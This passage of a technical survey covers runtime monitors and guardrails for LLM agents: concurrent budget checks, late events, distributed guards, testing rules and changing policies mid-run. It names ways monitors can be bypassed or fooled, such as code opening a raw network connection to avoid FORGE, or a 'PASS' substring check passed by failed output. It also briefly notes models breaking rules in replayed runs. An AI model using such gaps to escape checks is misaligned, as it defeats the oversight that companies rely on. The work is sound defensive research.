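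In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When Cedar received the current total as part of each request, an average of 80.8 transfers went through. A global lock, a hand-written transaction and MasuGate each allowed exactly 50.

Another test measured speed with 16 separate budgets. When the protected work took almost no time, MasuGate was 13% slower than a global lock. When that work took 10 milliseconds per transfer, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 for the global lock, because transfers from different budgets could overlap.

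The approval test had one transfer waiting for a person, a competing transfer from the same budget and 16 unrelated transfers.

| Method | Does the approved transfer go through? | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held during the wait | yes | 0 of 16 | waits |
| Recheck after approval | no | 16 of 16 | goes through |
| Lock on that budget only | yes | 16 of 16 | waits about a second, then fails |
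| Reservation | yes | 16 of 16 | fails immediately |

A recheck keeps spending within the limit but can waste the supervisor's time, so a reservation is better for a budget when approvals are slow. However, reservations added overhead under heavier load. With 64 teams and many pending approvals, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait when MasuGate used reservations, compared with 18.0% when it used rechecks.

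The largest test simulated 256 purchases with limits on daily cost, team budgets and stock. The workload was scripted and used no language model. Fixed delays stood in for model inference and the supervisor's review. The baselines were Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent.

| System | Purchases completed | Valid purchases | Purchases based on outdated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
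| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate with rechecks | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

These are averages over five runs. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its cost counter checks and charges in one step. But it made decisions about team budgets and stock before the database changed, and those limits failed. The comparison therefore shows the danger of connecting a policy engine to a database this way. A developer could connect either baseline more safely.

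MasuGate's tests also kept all the money and stock in one PostgreSQL database. Peng and Wu defer effects outside the database, such as bank payments, to future work. The spending rule would still need the separate steps for sending and settling a payment.

### Which payments count as spent

A shared total also depends on which records the program adds up. Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, describe a system in which an agent pays for each request to an online service. Each payment passes through four states:

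| State | Meaning | Counts towards daily spending? |
|---|---|---|
| CHALLENGED | the service has asked for payment | no |
| INITIATED | settlement has started | no |
| SETTLED | the system has accepted the payment and issued an access token | yes |
| CONSUMED | the agent has used the token | yes |

Leaving out CHALLENGED records prevents an agent from using up its budget by asking for prices. SETTLED payments count even if the agent never uses the token, because the money has already been spent.

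Leaving out INITIATED records is riskier. APEX only simulates the payment network, but with a real bank a payment could stay INITIATED for some time, during which another request could spend the same money. INITIATED payments should therefore count as reservations.

APEX also checks the budget before the transaction that settles the payment. If $90 of its $100 daily budget is already spent, two simultaneous $10 requests could both pass and bring the total to $110. The experiments don't test this case, and Uddin and colleagues leave concurrent use of a shared database to future work.

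### Events that arrive late

A monitor can also miss an event that has already happened. Suppose a separate machine fetches the page in event 4 of the example log, and its report of x@example.net reaches the monitor only after event 7. The monitor would find no untrusted address and allow the email.

*POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) presents a monitor that accepts events in any order. Each event has a time-stamp and a sequence number from the machine that produced it. If events 3 and 5 arrive without event 4, the monitor detects that an event is missing. It can then report "true", "false" or "unknown".

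In Klaedtke's example, a person who issues a ticket must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another. The table lists events in the order they arrive, with times measured from the first event.

| Event number | Time | Ticket issued by | New verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | Alice | none |
| 2 | 92 ms | Bob | none |
| 3 | 155 ms | Charlie | event 1 complies |
| 5 | 180 ms | Bob | event 2 violates the rule |
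| 6 | 503 ms | Charlie | event 5 complies |
| 4 | 167 ms | Charlie | event 4 complies; event 3 violates the rule |

POLÍMON reports Bob's violation before event 4 arrives, because the missing event could not change that verdict. It gives no verdict on Charlie's first ticket until the gap is filled. The missing event is another ticket from Charlie, issued only 12 milliseconds after the first, so the first ticket violates the rule. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) proves that filling a gap never reverses a verdict such a monitor has already given.

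When an agent guardrail's verdict is "unknown", the call should wait or fail. Sequence numbers reveal a missing event only when a later event arrives from the same machine, so the page fetcher should also send regular messages confirming that it has reported everything up to a given time. POLÍMON can use these messages, called watermarks, instead of sequence numbers.

Late events make monitoring slower. In the 2017 experiments, POLÍMON took around 1 second to check a minute of events at about 100 per second when they arrived in order. It took 3.5 seconds when their delays varied with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Those figures are for the easiest of four rules. POLÍMON is often five to ten times as fast as its predecessor, but it needs a unique time-stamp for every event and reasonably synchronised clocks, and its language cannot express sums.

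### Deciding from what one agent knows

Some systems have no central monitor, so each agent must decide from the information that has reached it. Bollig (2026) defines a logic for these decisions in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*. A guard, meaning a condition on the agent's next step, may use only events that are causally visible to that agent, which are its own events and any events connected to it by a chain of messages.

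In Bollig's example, a Committer agent may merge a software change only if a TestRunner agent has passed it. Part of the guard is

```
@TestRunner((status != failed AND status != pending)
             SINCE status = passed)
```

The condition holds when, as far as the Committer can know, the tests have passed and the TestRunner has since neither found a failure nor started a new round. Another condition requires the tests and the merge request to be for the same version, much as the approval rule requires the same order.

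Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass and then finds a failure, but its message about the failure is still on the way when the Committer decides whether to merge. The guard is true, so the merge goes ahead. Bollig gave a machine-checked proof in Lean that the monitor evaluates guards correctly, but a correctly evaluated guard can still allow a faulty change. A monitor with a central log of sent messages would have blocked this merge.

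The monitor keeps a vector clock, which records how many events from each agent are visible. Every message carries the sender's vector clock and the latest values that the guards need. The receiver copies only information newer than its own, so a late message can't overwrite newer values with old ones. For the code-review guard and four agents, this takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 KB to each message. In a test with 32 agents and a different formula, it added 17 KB.

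Causal Past Logic doesn't solve the problem of the last credit. If no message passes between Alice's agent and Bob's agent, neither agent can see the other's transfer. Each guard uses a total of 9, and both transfers go ahead.

### Which rules need a shared total

| Rule | Is a partial view enough? | Safe arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rule | no | one total per account, including reservations |
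| Email rate rule | no | one count for all agents, or a fixed share for each |
| Approval rule | yes, as written | any reliable record of the approval and its time |
| Confirmation rule | yes, if the refund is visible | a timer in the program that issues the refund |
| Address rule | yes, if labels travel with the data | labels on every message and shared file |

Fixed shares work well for the email rate rule. Three agents with limits of two, two and one email per minute can never send more than five per minute together. Fixed shares suit the spending rule less well, because dividing $1,000 equally among four gateways would limit each to $250 and block a single $400 payment even if the account had paid out nothing.

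Under the approval rule, missing an approval can only cause a false block. But if a supervisor can revoke approvals, or if each approval covers only one refund, an agent might miss a revocation or an earlier refund. The gateway then has to check a shared record as part of issuing the refund.

The program that issues refunds can enforce the confirmation rule without seeing all the other events. If it misses the agent's message to a customer, it sends a second message, which is usually harmless.

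An address on a page that one agent read can reach another agent only through a message, a file or other shared data. If labels follow all those routes, the address rule can be checked without a complete list of pages read across the company. The stricter formula, which forbids any address that has ever appeared on an untrusted page, does need that list, and if a page is reported late, an email to a forbidden address can get through.

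## Testing the rule and changing it safely

A monitor can give a wrong verdict because the formula doesn't express what its author meant, because the recorded events don't match what happened, or because the monitor evaluates the formula incorrectly. Any of these errors could make it block the legitimate payment at event 6 of the example log.

| Source of error | How it could block event 6 | Test |
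|---|---|---|
| Formula | the author wrote a 25-hour window | traces with known answers |
| Events | the log lists the blocked $200 payment as paid | comparison with the bank's records |
| Monitor | it keeps Monday's $400 payment after the window has passed | comparison with a second monitor |

When a verdict looks wrong, the easiest first check is to compare the log with the bank's records. If the log is right, the next step is to run a second monitor on the same formula and log. If both monitors give the same verdict, the formula is probably wrong.

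### Traces with known answers

A boundary trace is a short invented run that falls just inside or just outside a limit. Someone who knows what the company wants, ideally not the formula's author, should write down the correct verdicts before anyone runs the monitor. For the spending rule, a useful set is:

| Calls | Correct verdict on the last call | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| pay(A, 600), then pay(A, 400) an hour later | allow, total exactly $1,000 | "less than" instead of "at most" |
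| pay(A, 600), then pay(A, 401) an hour later | block | a limit that is too high |
| pay(A, 600) on Monday and Tuesday, both at 09:00:00 | allow, the first is exactly 24 hours old | a window that includes its endpoint |
| the same, but on Tuesday at 08:59:59 | block | a total that resets at midnight |
| pay(A, 600) twice, an hour apart | block | equal payments counted once |
| pay(A, 1200) as the account's first payment | block | a total that leaves out the requested call |
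| pay(A, 900), pay(A, 200), then pay(A, 100) | allow, the $200 never left | blocked calls counted as paid |
| pay(A, 600), then pay(a, 600) | block, if the bank treats both names as one account | names compared letter by letter |

If one person owns accounts A and B in the last trace, the formula lets that person pay out $2,000 a day. A company that wants a limit per person has to record the account owner with each payment and group payments by owner.

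The other rules have boundaries too. The monitor should allow a refund of exactly $100 without an approval, a larger refund whose approval is exactly 30 minutes old, and a sixth email exactly 60 seconds after the first. For the confirmation rule, the most useful trace is a single refund followed by no events, because it tests whether the monitor's clock works.

One way to test the traces themselves is to change the formula deliberately and check that at least one verdict changes. The example log fails this test when the limit is raised from $1,000 to $1,050. None of its nine verdicts change, because account A's totals jump from $900 to $1,100.

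### Checking rules that a language model drafted

A language model can turn a policy document into formulas quickly, but it may leave out a condition or invent one. For FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues run two checks on a drafted policy. The coverage check tests whether each requirement in the document has at least one formal rule, and the faithfulness check tests whether each formal rule is justified by a passage in the document. A draft that fails either check needs revision, though sometimes the fault is an ambiguity in the document.

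A rule can pass both checks and still be too loose. FORGE's airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation, for any reservation. A customer who agrees to change one booking therefore also satisfies the rule for the next one. This is the same as the approval rule's wrong-order problem. Reviewers can catch it by splitting each sentence into its conditions, such as "above $100", "same order" and "previous 30 minutes", and checking each one separately.

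In ContrAgent, a person reviews an English translation of each formula. The translation of G(refund → P approve) might be "every refund must come after an approval", which sounds close to what the company wanted. The reviewer has to notice that "of the same order" is missing. If a language model writes the translation, it should see only the formula, since a model that has read the original policy might add the missing words.

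ContrAgent also looks for conflicting rules by checking whether any run could satisfy every rule's assumption and guarantee together. If none could, it lists the minimal conflicting sets, meaning sets that stop being contradictory if any one rule is removed. It skips sets whose assumptions already contradict each other, such as one rule for premium customers and another for everyone else, because those rules never apply together.

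This search can miss conflicts that arise only after a particular call. Suppose one rule requires the agent's next action after a refund to be a message, and another requires it to be a log entry. A run without refunds satisfies both rules, so the search finds no conflict. Adding the condition "at least one refund occurs" reveals it.

These checks don't show whether a rule fits the data the tools return. Besides the hotel whose name didn't match the database, *Sapien* describes a check that rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records stored it as a one-time payment. Similar mistakes can let through calls that should be blocked. One of FORGE's example policies allows a coding agent to publish its changes only after a security scan has passed. As printed, the rule is satisfied if the scan's output contains the letters "PASS" anywhere, so a failed scan that mentions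 a "PASSWORD" would satisfy it. Running each draft on real tool outputs, including failed ones, is an easy way to find such errors.

### Comparing the log with outside records

The monitor's log can be wrong even if every formula is right, and both ContrAgent and FORGE rely on accurate events. The best check is to compare the log with a record that the agent's software didn't write. Every night, the company can match the log against the bank's list of payments by payment identifier, since times and amounts may repeat.

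| Bank's records | Monitor's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| payment | no payment | a call bypassed the monitor, or an employee paid by hand |
| no payment | payment | the payment failed or is still pending |
| $500 | $5.00 | one system uses dollars and the other cents |
| two payments | one payment | a retry went through twice |

The first row is the most serious because a call that never reached the monitor is not in the log, so no test that uses only the log can find it. FORGE, for example, intercepts tool calls and requests made through common web libraries, but code can avoid it by opening a raw network connection. The company should also attempt a small payment from the agent's machine without going through the gateway, and check that the payment fails.

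For email, the mail server's delivery log does the same job. It may show that one send_email call reached three people because the agent also copied two others. If the application records only the first recipient, the address rule never checks the other two.

Events can also be missing temporarily. Palumbo and colleagues note that FORGE's wait for earlier events can fail when a tool starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message before FORGE has recorded it. A test should therefore include a slow tool running in parallel with others.

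### What VeriMon's proof covers

Schneider and colleagues proved that every violation VeriMon reports is a real one under the definition of the logic. They also proved that if the events so far already settle that a violation has occurred, VeriMon reports it after finitely many further events. Both results hold for every formula that VeriMon accepts and every log whose time-stamps never decrease.

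The proof assistant Isabelle checked about 3,000 lines of definitions and proofs, then generated the program from them. The proof doesn't cover MonPoly's parsers or the roughly 130 lines of code that connect them to the generated program. It also doesn't cover speed. On one formula with past and future operators, the first version of VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second, compared with MonPoly's 23,000. The company must itself test the guardrail code that saves the monitor's state and restores it after a blocked call, because the proof doesn't cover that code either.

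To test MonPoly and DejaVu against VeriMon, Schneider and colleagues generated random formulas with two to five operators and up to six variables, 1,000 for each combination of sizes. They ran each formula on four random logs of 20 to 100 time-points. Values in the logs came from a range of a billion numbers, so two events would almost never have shared a value by chance. The generator therefore repeated recent values.

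The tests uncovered two errors in MonPoly. After reading a whole log, it could report a violation one position past the end, such as at a tenth event in the nine-event example log. The second error, in heavily optimised code, gave wrong answers for some formulas that combine AND NOT with SINCE when two copies of the same subformula listed their variables in different orders.

DejaVu differed from the standard definition in three ways, all involving equality or arithmetic. It couldn't read formulas that contained only comparisons. As documented, a variable used in a comparison ranges only over values that have already appeared, which changed the result of some formulas unexpectedly. DejaVu also left constants written in the formula out of that range, so a rule that required the event P(24) raised no alarm when P(24) was missing, because 24 had never appeared in the log.

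A company can test its own formulas in the same way. Random logs for the spending rule should use three or four accounts and a few round amounts, so that payments often reach the limit and equal payments often fall in the same window.

### From old logs to enforcement

**Replaying old traces first** takes little work and quickly reveals rules that the agent breaks all the time. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded customer-service runs against 37 rules. Claude 3.7, an old model, completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a rule. Most of these failures came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude had done so in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed compliantly in all four attempts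 rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Enforcing the rule immediately would have interrupted almost every run over what is probably a harmless habit.

**The monitor next checks live calls without blocking any.** It only records its verdicts. The number of alarms can differ from the number of calls that enforcement would block. In the example log, the $200 payment at event 5 would go through. Account A's total at event 6 would then be $1,100 instead of $900, so the monitor would raise a second alarm for a payment that enforcement would have allowed. Reviewers should therefore look at the first alarm in each series separately from the later ones.

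**Measuring false blocks and misses.** To count false blocks, a person reviews the flagged calls and decides which ones the company meant to allow. Even a low rate of false blocks can create a lot of work. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of 10,000 payments a day, staff will have 50 false blocks to handle every day.

Misses are harder to count because nothing flags them. Reviewers can look for them in a random sample of allowed calls and in differences between the log and the bank's records, and testers can plant violations to see whether they are caught. Small samples give little reassurance. In one replay, ContrAgent's rules caught all three unsafe runs by the model o1, but a checker that catches only 37% of violations would do the same about one time in 20. Finding no false blocks in 300 calls is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

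**Enforcement** can then start with one team or a small group of accounts. If a violation would be expensive and irreversible, as with large payments, it may be worth enforcing the rule earlier and accepting more false blocks. Runs with a blocked call need to be measured separately, because the average over all runs can hide the effect of blocking. FORGE's average gain on airline tasks, for example, was 6.8 percentage points overall, but 31.1 points among the 33 combinations of task and model in which it blocked at least one call. At another company, the same overall average could hide a group of users whose tasks now always fail.

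### Changing a rule during a run

When a company changes a rule while agents are working, the new monitor may need events that the old one has already deleted. Suppose that at 09:35 on Tuesday, the company in the example log replaces its limit of $1,000 in 24 hours with $1,500 in 48 hours. Account A has paid out $1,300 in the past two days, so the new limit should leave it $200. But the old monitor's table contains only the payments of $500 and $400. If the new monitor starts from that table, it calculates a total of $900 and allows another $600.

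Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, study when a monitor can switch rules using only its stored state. They require every later verdict to be the same as if the monitor had checked the new rule from the beginning. In one example, the law shortens the deadline for notifying a user from 30 days to 15. The monitor can switch because it already stores how long each notification has been outstanding.

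The old monitor can't switch to a rule that each notification must follow the previous one within 30 days, because it stores nothing about notifications if the system hasn't processed any data. Its state is then the same whether the system sent a notification 30 days ago or never sent one. A day later, the new rule is broken in the first case but not in the second.

The way an author writes a formula can also affect whether the monitor can switch to a new rule later. "Ann has approved, or Bob has approved" and "Ann or Bob has approved" mean the same thing, but a typical monitor stores two facts for the first (whether Ann has approved and whether Bob has) and one for the second (whether either has). If the company later decides that only Ann may approve, the monitor can switch from the first version but not from the second.

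| Change | Does MonPoly's stored state suffice? | What happens if the company switches anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the spending limit to $800 | yes | – |
| Shorten the spending window to 12 hours | yes | – |
| Extend the spending window to 48 hours | no | payments above the limit can go through for 24 hours |
| Accept approvals for 60 minutes instead of 30 | no | false blocks for up to 30 minutes |
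| Introduce the address rule | no | emails to addresses from earlier pages can go through indefinitely |

The missing approvals can only cause false blocks, so that change is safe to make immediately. The missing payments and addresses can cause violations, so the new monitor needs the history first.

Hublet and colleagues show that, for rules about the past that use only yes-or-no facts, a program can decide whether a switch is possible. But with real-valued time, the running time can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials in the size of the formulas. For rules with variables, they cite a method for MonPoly that works for some pairs of rules but misses some possible switches. If there are only a few rules, comparing the old and new windows by hand is easier.

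The general remedy is to replay the log through the new monitor before it takes over. Sapien's prototype does this whenever a second policy fills a gap in the first. The replay is quick because the log covers only one task. For a company-wide rule, the log has to go back at least as far as the longest window the company might want. It should also include events that no current rule uses. If the application had recorded the addresses on untrusted pages from the start, a company that introduced the address rule on Tuesday morning could still block event 7.

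Replay applies the new rule to old events, which may not be what the company wants. Suppose the company shortens the deadline in the confirmation rule from ten minutes to five, and the agent issued a refund seven minutes ago but has not yet sent a message. The new monitor immediately reports a violation, although the agent still had three minutes under the old rule. To avoid this, the application can record the rule's version with each refund, and the formula can apply the shorter deadline only to refunds made after the change.
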